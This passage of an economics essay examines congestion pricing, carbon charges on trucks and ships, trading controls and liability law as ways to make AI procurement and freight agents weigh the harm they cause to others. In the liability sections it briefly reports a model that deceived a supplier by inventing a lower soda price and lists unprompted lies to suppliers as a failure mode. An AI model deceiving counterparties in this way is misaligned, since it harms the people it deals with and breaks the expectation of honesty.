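Drivers paid $573.1 million under New York City's congestion pricing scheme between January and October 2025, and the scheme cost $105.3 million to run, according to CiTTi Magazine. The rest goes to public transport. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* reports that the car toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

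Opponents have fought the scheme in court from the start. The Trump administration tried to revoke federal approval, which a judge ruled unlawful in spring 2026. The government was still appealing in November (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). A week later, the Federal Highway Administration offered other large cities $100 million in grants for traffic schemes that can include congestion charges (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). A federal appeals court has also rejected a challenge from two suburban counties (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). Such disputes can weaken a charge even if it survives them, because a carrier that expects a court to cancel the toll has little reason to reorganise its deliveries.

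### Carbon prices on trucks and ships

Germany's truck toll is similar to the charge in the truck-and-rail example. Since December 2023 it has included €200 per tonne of carbon dioxide, along with older charges for road wear, air pollution and noise. Suppose again that the truck emits 0.7 tonnes and rail costs €100 more. The carbon charge adds €140 to the truck's price and nothing to rail's, so the agent books rail. The EU also plans to bring road fuel into a separate permit market, but in late 2025 its institutions agreed to delay the start from 2027 to 2028.

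Large ships have needed EU permits for their emissions since 2024. The requirement covered 40% of emissions in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and it covers 100% from 2026. Emissions count in full on voyages between EU ports and at half on voyages between an EU port and a port outside the EU.

Burning a tonne of fuel oil produces about 3.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the average 2025 permit price of about €73 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the permits for that fuel cost about €230. The fuel itself cost $668.50 a tonne in Rotterdam in early December 2026, according to the price list beside Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). On a voyage within the EU, the permits therefore add at least a third to the fuel bill.

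The simplified rule for ships, that fuel use per mile rises with the square of speed, gives an idea of how a voyage-planning agent would respond. If the ship costs D per hour to run, fuel costs P, and k is a constant for the ship, then

cost per mile = D/v + P × k × v²

This is lowest when v³ = D/(2Pk), so the best speed is inversely proportional to the cube root of the fuel price. If permits raise that price by 35%, the agent slows the ship by about 10% and burns about 18% less fuel per mile, with no change to its objective. But if the contract demands full speed, or the port serves ships in order of arrival, the agent still has a reason to sail fast, even though the permits make it more expensive.

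Regional charges also encourage detours. A container ship from Asia could stop just outside the EU so that the charge applied only to the short last leg. The EU therefore ignores such stops at two large transfer ports, Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt. An agent that compares the cost of every possible route would be good at finding other ports that the rule doesn't cover.

A worldwide price would remove this problem, and the IMO came close to adopting one. The IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025) reports that it approved draft measures combining a standard for cleaner fuel with payments from ships that missed it. In October 2025, opponents led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the measures. On 4 December 2026, member states postponed the decision again, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay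 at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that under this outline the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The outline gives cost-minimising agents less reason to meet their targets than the earlier draft did. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that a company whose ship misses its target could invest in cleaner shipping projects and earn a return, whereas the earlier draft would have made it pay. If the shortfall came to $1 million, investing that sum at a normal return would cost the owner almost nothing, while a payment would cost the full $1 million.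 An agent planning the next voyage would therefore have hardly any reason to avoid missing the target again.

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants global IMO rules to replace regional carbon prices so that shipowners do not pay twice for the same emissions.

### Tests, limits and halts in financial markets

It is hard to set a charge for harm that is rare and sudden. Before the flash crash, nobody could have estimated how much the fund's next thousand sales would cost other people. Financial regulators therefore rely mainly on tests and limits.

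The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must check that it stays within preset credit or capital limits, and must reject orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The broker has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The EU's MiFID II standards, in force since 2018, cover the software in more detail. Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it and make sure it will not contribute to disorderly trading, even when markets are under stress. The firm must also monitor the algorithm in real time and have a kill switch that cancels all its open orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply (a circuit breaker). They may also charge higher fees to traders who cancel many orders, a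 simple corrective charge for crowding the exchange's systems.

These controls have a mixed record. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. SEC Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, but the SEC found that Knight had not linked the account involved to the firm's limits on total exposure, and fined it $12 million. Most of Knight's loss was a gain to the traders on the other side, and the firm failed to prevent it despite already having a strong financial reason to do so.

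Circuit breakers have a better record, though it depends on their design. Prices steadied after the five-second pause in 2010. In March 2020, market-wide halts interrupted American stock trading on four days, and trading resumed each time without a crash like the one in 2010. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within days, after they had closed the market early twice. Many observers blamed the falls on traders rushing to sell before a halt could stop them. The benefit of any of these controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe the crashes that would have happened without them.

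Several of these controls have a natural counterpart in purchasing:

| Trading control | Version for a procurement agent | Harm it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under stress | Trial runs with shortages and false alarms | Overordering that drains a supplier's stock |
| Limits on each order | A cap on orders relative to the firm's own sales | Order swings further up the chain |
| Kill switch | A way to stop all new orders at once | The same bad order placed many times |
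| Circuit breaker | A pause across a platform when orders surge | Agents reacting to one another |

An order cap would remove most of the swing in the earlier supply-chain example, where a 10% rise in customer purchases sent the factory's output from 100 units to 180 and then down to 60. Suppose no firm may order, or make, more than 110% of what its own customers have just bought. The wholesaler then orders 132 units instead of 140, and the factory makes 145 and then 103. The cap would also slow restocking after a real shortage, so firms would need a way to lift it.

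These controls are weaker in procurement than on exchanges. Cancelling an open order on an exchange does little harm to other traders, but a supplier may already have bought materials or started production. A procurement agent's kill switch should therefore stop new orders without automatically cancelling existing ones, or the supplier will bear the loss from the owner's mistake. Orders on an exchange can also all be checked in one place, while firms buy through many platforms and by email. None of these controls deals with steady harm, since a diesel truck booked at a normal price would pass every check.

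### Ending the race to be first

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 as a remedy for high-speed trading races. An exchange could, for example, match orders in batches ten times a second, at a single price each time. A trader who is 5 millionths of a second faster than a rival would then benefit only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens about one time in 20,000.

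Batching also makes traders compete on price rather than speed. In the earlier example, the fastest trader took an old £10.00 offer for a share now worth £10.02. In an auction, all the traders have time to bid, and their bids push the price up towards £10.02, so the firm with the old offer loses little.

The evidence for this remedy is still mostly indirect. Aquilina and colleagues calculated the savings, but no exchange has tested their estimate. Taiwan's stock exchange showed that a large market can match orders in batches every few seconds, but it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so many have little reason to make speed less valuable.

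Purchasing agents already use batches when they collect bids and compare them together. First-come booking of unloading slots, berths and scarce stock instead rewards whichever agent checks most often. A yard could collect requests until noon the day before and then allocate all the slots at once. The closest working example is the queue at Los Angeles and Long Beach, which also removed the reward for arriving first. Emissions per voyage fell after that change.

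### Fees on agents' messages and shared data

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose building charges into the markets where AI agents deal with each other. The paper, from Google DeepMind, is mainly about the danger that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general AI. But the charges address a problem that ordinary procurement agents could cause much sooner, which is sending far too many messages because each one costs almost nothing.

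Suppose 1,000 carriers could move a load, and their costs are spread evenly at random between $400 and $500. Each quotes its cost, and preparing the quote costs it 5 cents in computing. If the agent asks n carriers, the lowest quote is on average 400 + 100/(n + 1) dollars. If asking is free, the agent asks all 1,000 and pays about $400.10. If each request costs it 5 cents, it stops after 44, because the next quote would save less than 5 cents on average, and it pays about $402.22 for the load. The other 956 requests would have saved the shipper about $2.12 on the load and cost the carriers $47.80.

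Tomašev and colleagues' most detailed example is a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. The database would therefore charge for each new entry based on its similarity to existing ones, so an entry that was 95% redundant would cost a lot and a new, verifiable one would cost little. Unlike a flat fee per entry, this fee would rise with the harm. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each kind of database would need its own way of estimating what an entry is worth.

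The paper also suggests circuit breakers that act in steps. The market would first raise fees for the agents involved or limit how many requests they can make, and would pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

These proposals have not been tried, but financial markets offer some evidence about message fees. In 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders according to how many messages they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that high-frequency traders sent fewer messages, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so other investors paid more. Many of the messages had been updates to useful offers. A fee on procurement agents could similarly discourage a supplier from promptly warning about a delay,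 so warnings should probably be free.

Fees also affect who joins the market, because agents can avoid them by trading elsewhere. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the business moved to London. A platform can charge for requests only if carriers and shippers gain enough from using it to stay.

### Bargaining on behalf of the people affected

In the first example of the two trucks, 6,000 residents each lost one cent when the shipper chose the diesel truck, too little to be worth negotiating over. Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, argued in a 2025 essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, that AI agents could make such negotiations cheap enough to be worthwhile. An agent with information about its user's interests could watch for projects that affect them and negotiate with thousands of other agents at once.

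A deal looks more promising when one agreement covers a whole year. If 5,000 such trucks pass in that time, cleaner ones would save the residents $300,000, or $50 each, and cost the shipper $150,000, or $25 per resident. The $25 difference leaves room for a deal if an agent costs its user a few dollars a year. A government would not need to estimate the harm, because the residents' agents would report what clean air is worth to each of them.

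However, the residents' agents might not honestly report how much the exhaust bothers their users. If the shipper has the right to use diesel trucks, the residents have to pay it to stop. Each resident's agent does best by claiming that its user does not mind the exhaust, because the air will be just as clean if the neighbours pay. When every agent does this, nobody pays and the shipper keeps using diesel trucks.

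Giving the residents the right to refuse creates the opposite problem. Suppose the cleaner truck costs $480, so using diesel saves the shipper $400,000 a year and harms the residents by $300,000. The diesel trucks should run, and each resident should receive at least $50. But if every resident can block the deal, one resident's agent can ask for $75 and will probably get it, because that adds only $25 to the total. If all 6,000 ask for $75, the total is $450,000 and the deal fails. Faster negotiation does not solve this. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, no form of voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining can in general guarantee every worthwhile deal. A single agent for the whole street would avoid the vetoes, but it might accept $50 per person on behalf of someone with asthma who suffers far more.

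Bargaining power is also unequal. A family that cannot spare $25 will offer less for clean air than a rich family with equally sensitive lungs, so trucks would tend to end up on poorer streets. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the side in a greater hurry got a much smaller share, and a shipper with several possible routes can usually wait longer than the people who live on one of them.

Bargaining also needs a clear starting point. If residents pay shippers not to use diesel trucks, a shipper that already planned to use clean ones could threaten to use diesel to collect the payment. To prevent this, a court or government has to decide who has which rights and what each firm would have done without the payment, which is much of the work of setting a charge.

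Harm that crosses borders is the hardest case. A ship's carbon dioxide affects people in every country, including many who have no agent and many who are not yet born, and no single court could enforce a deal on all of them. In the IMO talks, governments already negotiate on behalf of the people affected. The parties are few enough to meet in one building, and the meetings cost very little compared with what is at stake. Even so, the governments have twice failed to adopt a carbon price because they disagree about who should pay.

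## Liability: who pays after the harm

A corrective charge requires an estimate of the harm before it happens. Under liability, a court decides afterwards who caused a loss and how much they owe. The prospect of paying can still change what a firm does beforehand, so economists treat liability as a kind of price.

### Expected liability as a price

Suppose an option causes harm worth L to other people, and on average they recover a share q of it. The average includes victims who never sue, lose in court or settle for little. The firm's expected liability is q × L. If victims recover everything, liability works like a charge for the full harm, and the agent books rail.

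If victims recover only one fifth of the harm, the truck's $300 of harm adds $60 to its $1,000 price, and rail's $80 adds $16 to its $1,100 price. The agent then compares $1,060 with $1,116 and still books the truck. It switches to rail only if victims recover more than 45% of the harm. Below that level, lawsuits compensate some victims but do not move any of the 10,000 shipments to rail.

Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding victims more than they lost. If victims recover for one fifth of the harm, awards of five times the loss would make total damages equal the total harm, and awards above about 2.3 times the loss would make the agent choose rail. American courts can award such punitive damages, but normally only for malicious or reckless conduct, which does not include booking a legal truck.

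Liability can even push the agent toward the more harmful option if some victims find it easier to sue than others. Neighbours can easily identify a railway, which is one large company with a depot, but a passing truck is gone in seconds. If victims recover all of rail's harm and one fifth of the truck's, the agent compares $1,180 for rail with $1,060 for the truck, and the truck's advantage grows from $100 to $120.

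The agent also needs a figure for the expected liability. A lawsuit may come years after the shipment, and the carrier's quote reflects that risk only if the carrier expects to pay and has raised its bid. If the shipper itself is liable, it has to add the expected liability, q × L, to the agent's objective, as it would a shadow price.

### Careful trips and unnecessary trips

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took too little care. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Under strict liability, the injurer pays no matter how careful it was.

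The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead firms to take proper care, but only strict liability makes them consider how much of a harmful activity to do. Suppose a carrier could make five trips a day, worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to it after fuel and wages. Each trip causes an expected $100 of accident harm to others, or $40 if the carrier spends $10 checking the brakes. Skipping the check is negligent because a $10 check prevents an expected $60 of harm.

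| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the carrier counts per trip | $10 | $50 |
| Trips it makes | 5 | 3 |
| Value of those trips | $300 | $240 |
| Brake checks | $50 | $30 |
| Harm to others | $200 | $120 |
| Gain to everyone together | $50 | $90 |

The carrier checks its brakes under either rule. Under negligence, it owes nothing for any harm once it has done so, and it therefore makes a trip that is worth $20 to it but costs everyone together $50. A court could find the carrier careless for making the trip at all, but it would need to know the trip's value to the carrier, and courts normally consider only how carefully the firm drove.

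This matters for agents because they make it easier to do more, such as ordering express deliveries and changing orders at the last minute. A company may make each delivery carefully and still make far too many.

Agents may also raise the standard of care. A clerk might spend twenty minutes, or $10 of paid time, looking up a carrier's crash record. If the check prevents $2 of expected harm, the clerk can reasonably skip it. An agent can do the same check for a few cents, so under Hand's test its owner would be negligent not to require it.

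Strict liability gives victims less reason to avoid harm because they expect compensation. In Coase's example, a compensated farmer keeps planting where cattle will trample the crop. Courts can limit this problem by reducing payments to victims who were careless themselves. The problem is more serious for crops and business losses than for injuries, which most people try to avoid even if they would be compensated.

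### The firm, the vendor and the model developer

When a human buyer makes a deal for a firm, the law of agency binds the firm if the buyer had authority, or if the firm led the other side to believe the buyer did. Employers also pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. This gives employers a reason to choose and supervise their staff well.

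Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee or be negligent. Responsibility for contracts is still fairly clear, because American state laws on electronic contracts generally bind a firm to agreements its software makes, even if no person reviewed them. Firms also have trouble avoiding responsibility for information their software gives customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

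Liability is harder to assign when the harm falls on strangers. Some legal scholars, including Anat Lior, want courts to treat an AI agent like an employee, so that its owner is liable for what it does. Without such a rule, a victim who sues for negligence has to show that a person at the firm was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the software. A firm is also generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, so someone hit by an outside carrier's truck would normally sue the carrier, and would have a claim against the shipper mainly if the shipper had carelessly chosen an unsafe carrier.

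The shipper's software vendor and the developer of the underlying language model may also have contributed. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to some of the failures described earlier, his principle gives different answers:

| Failure | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| Delivery targets that no legal trip can meet | The firm using the agent |
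| A software crash that suppliers see as an order for zero units | The vendor |
| Lies to suppliers that nobody asked for | The model developer |
| Sixty copies of an agent booking the same unloading slot | The vendor, which knows how many copies it has sold |

A court can apply this principle only if it knows which failure occurred, and a person hurt by a truck rarely knows that. Joint and several liability helps because it lets the victim collect the whole loss from any liable party and leaves the parties to divide it among themselves. If a court assigns 50% of a $100,000 loss to the shipper, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the developer, and the vendor is bankrupt, the victim can still collect the full $100,000 from the other two. The disadvantage is that a rich developer may have to pay for its customers' mistakes.

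The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill on product liability that would treat the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would also base each party's share of liability on its actual contribution to the harm.

The AI LEAD Act, a US bill from 2025, would put more of the burden on developers. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design and missing warnings, among others. Deployers, the firms that use or operate the system, could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, developers include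 anyone who designs or substantially modifies a product, so a vendor that builds a freight agent on another company's model would probably count as one.

The dismissal rule would protect a small shop that bought a faulty product in good faith. It could also protect a shipper that instructed a working product to minimise only price, because a court would be unlikely to call that misuse of a purchasing agent. The developer would then be the remaining defendant, even though it had little control over the instruction that caused the harm.

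### Contracts, insurance and firms that cannot pay

Firms often move liability between themselves by contract. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover what another has to pay. If every party understood the risks, moving liability would do no damage, because a customer that took on an extra $50 of expected liability would pay $50 less for the software.

Customers usually cannot inspect a model well enough to find its faults. Suppose a model used by 1,000 firms has a fault that will cost outsiders $50,000 in total unless the developer spends $10,000 to fix it. If each firm has agreed to cover its own $50 share and does not know about the fault, the developer saves $10,000 by leaving it in. The Future of Life Institute objects that AI developers use business contracts to pass these costs to customers, and its model bills would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's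 liability. A complete ban would also block some sensible agreements, such as a shipper's promise to pay for accidents caused by its own impossible deadlines.

Insurance can make carriers pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. If an insurer charges carriers more for old brakes or a bad crash record, the difference appears in their bids and a price-minimising agent responds to it. A flat premium for every truck gives the agent no such reason to choose a safer carrier. Insurers find it hard to price the risks of new kinds of agent because they have few past claims to learn from.

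Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance in a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million, and if the claims are independent it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use one model that has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A firm without cover bears the risk directly, which gives it more reason to be careful but leaves its victims worse off if it cannot pay.

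In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a small carrier has $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of a crash that does $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the carrier can lose only its $100,000, so its own expected loss is $1,000. If it makes 1,000 trips a year, it can bid $19 a trip less than an equally dangerous carrier that could pay in full. An agent looking for the lowest price would therefore tend to pick the carriers least able to compensate victims.

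Compulsory insurance reduces this advantage. Federal rules have required most interstate freight carriers to hold at least $750,000 of coverage since the 1980s, although inflation has cut its real value by more than half. If its premium matched its risk, the small carrier would count about $8,500 of the $20,000. A shipper can improve on this by having its agent reject carriers without enough coverage for a serious crash, but it has little reason to do so if it will not be sued.

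### The law in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bil​l No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

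The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban in AB 316 "narrow but targeted". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A shipper could therefore blame its vendor, and the vendor could blame the shipper's instructions. AB 316 also doesn't create strict liability, so a victim suing for negligence still has to prove that someone took too little care.

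The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether customers run it on a device or use it through the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use in the EU after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one that results from an AI system's continued learning, can bring them under the new rules.

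Under the directive, a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a vendor builds a defective language model into its freight agent, the victim can claim compensation from both the vendor and the model's developer. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a large shipper would not avoid liability by writing its own agent.

The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts must sometimes presume these things. They must do so when a manufacturer withholds evidence a court has ordered it to disclose, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions, and can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have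 discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive covers these losses:

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property or data |
| Damage to property that a person uses at least partly for private purposes | Property used only for work |
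| Lost or corrupted data not used for work | Data used for work |
| | Privacy violations and discrimination on their own |

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a supplier's company cannot use it to recover the cost of a bad order. Other national laws may still cover some of the losses the directive omits.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive therefore does not impose strict liability in Shavell's full sense. An agent that works properly and books a legal diesel truck is probably not defective, so its maker pays nothing for the exhaust, however many trucks the agent books. Like negligence, a defect test gives firms little reason to limit how much they do.

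The directive also targets manufacturers and sellers rather than firms that merely use someone else's product. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence victims needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. It announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal and did so that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Victims who want to sue a firm for using an agent carelessly therefore depend on national laws. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for European legislation with Brando Benifei,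 a member of the European Parliament.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal for protecting outsiders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill's discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that states could build on. It is not yet law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

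The word "unintended" would matter a great deal in freight, because a court would have to decide whether it covers the unwanted side effects of an intended action. A model that lied to a supplier without being asked to might fall within the rule. If it booked the cheapest truck, however, it would be doing what its owner intended, and the harm to residents would be a side effect.

Another draft, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A draft AI AGENT Act from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would require agents to act transparently in their user's best interest. This would protect users from agents that secretly serve someone else, but not people outside the deal, because an agent that faithfully serves a shipper would still book the truck to save $100.

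### The argument over strict liability

Supporters of strict liability for AI argue that fault is hard to prove, because a victim who cannot see how a model was trained or tested cannot easily show what a careful developer would have done differently. The Future of Life Institute also compares frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to activities such as blasting, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil makes a similar case in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disasters too large for any developer to pay for. The institute's strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm by frontier models, so it would not apply to a warehouse worker's injury or the harm from a queue of trucks.

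The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that it would only "make AI developers pay for the harm they cause". A system that does more good than harm should still be worth building.

Full liability can discourage developers from offering useful agents, but this is less of a problem when the people who benefit also pay. Suppose an agent creates $100 of benefits and $20 of harm, and its developer keeps only $10 of the benefits. With full liability, the developer loses $10 and may withdraw the agent, although society would lose a net benefit of $80. If the other $90 goes to paying customers, the developer can raise its price by $20 and keep offering the agent. If most of it goes to people who pay nothing, such as users of a free model, the developer cannot. Procurement agents mostly save money for the firms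 that buy them, so this objection to full liability is fairly weak for them.

Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) argues for judging some automated systems by negligence, because applying strict liability only to software can discourage employers from replacing people with safer systems. Suppose human dispatchers cause $40 of accident harm per trip, $10 of it through carelessness, and software would cause only $20. If people are judged by negligence and software by strict liability, an employer pays $10 with the dispatchers and $20 with the software, so it has a reason to keep the more dangerous option. Applying strict liability to both would also solve this, since the employer would then pay $40 or $20, but would require a much larger change in the law.

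Critics also disagree about who should be liable. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* argues that people can assess the risks of specific applications more rationally than those of general models. It calls for the law to separate users' liability from researchers' and suggests protections for language-model developers. This separation works well for a freight agent when the harm comes from the shipper's instructions, since the developer may not even know that its model is booking trucks. It works poorly when the model itself lies or breaks rules across many applications, because the developer can fix that once for everyone.

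Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability with offers of immunity for developers that accept outside audits or disclose more. The RISE Act of 2025, in the text on congress.wiki, gives developers conditional immunity for certain errors. In principle, immunity makes companies more willing to reveal problems. But it also removes a developer's liability for whatever it covers, so outsiders benefit only if the disclosures lead someone to prevent the harm.

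### Which harms lead to a claim

Injured workers can claim more easily because they know who their employer is, medical records show their loss, and the software may have logged the pace of work. American employers already pay for most work injuries through workers' compensation, a form of strict liability with limited payments. In return, workers generally cannot sue them. In the warehouse example, the faster pace saved the employer $400,000 and caused 20 extra injuries, for which it paid $15,000 each. The faster pace would lose money if the employer had to pay more than $20,000 per injury, so higher compensation could discourage it without covering the whole loss. An injured worker may also be able to sue an outside vendor whose software set a dangerous pace, but there is no vendor to sue if the employer wrote its own software.

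A pedestrian hit by a delivery rider has an equally clear injury, but the rider may have no money and the platform may call the rider self-employed. A supplier deceived by an agent can sue for fraud or misrepresentation if it discovers the lie, and the negotiation usually leaves a written record. But the loss may be too small to justify the legal fees. One model, for example, invented a lower price for soda to try to save $350.

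Liability for truck exhaust is much harder to establish. Suppose exhaust causes 20 of the 100 cases of asthma in a neighbourhood. No child can show that it was more likely than not the cause, which is the usual standard in American civil courts, so nobody recovers anything. If it caused 60 of the 100, every child could meet that standard, but each would still have to show whose trucks were responsible. If they all did, the carriers would pay for 40 cases they did not cause.

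Courts have sometimes held companies liable without proof of which one caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue the makers of a drug without knowing which one had made the pills her mother took, with each company paying according to its share of the market. Courts could similarly divide the cost of exhaust by type of engine and miles driven, which routing software already records. But the result would be close to a mileage charge with legal fees added, and a government could collect such a charge before anyone falls ill.

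Carbon dioxide has even more sources and victims. In May 2025, a German appeal court accepted in principle that a large emitter could be liable for a share of climate damage, but it rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too low. RWE accounts for a little under half a percent of the world's historical industrial emissions, while no court could trace a particular flood to the 0.7 tonnes from one truck.

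Claims over order swings often fail for a legal reason as well as a practical one. A factory that pays overtime one week and stands idle the next has suffered a pure economic loss, which courts often refuse to compensate when the two sides have no contract. The economist William Bishop defended this rule in 1982, arguing that many such losses are gains to someone else. This is a good reason to deny a claim by a haulier that loses a contract to a cheaper rival, but wasted overtime is a real cost. The factory can best protect itself through its contract with the wholesaler, by charging for late changes and cancellations. The wholesaler then has a reason to put similar terms in its contract with the retailer. Buyers who pay collusive prices have a separate claim under competition law.

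Drivers delayed by other drivers usually have no legal claim, and giving them one would not reduce congestion. In the two-road example, all 1,000 drivers choose the short road. Each driver delays the others by a total of about 60 minutes and loses about 60 minutes to delays caused by the others. If they all had to compensate each other, each would owe and receive the same amount, so the short road would be as attractive as before. A toll works because drivers pay it to someone else and are not compensated for their own delays. Shavell made a similar proposal in 2020 for collisions between autonomous vehicles, in which the owners would be strictly liable but pay the damages to the state.
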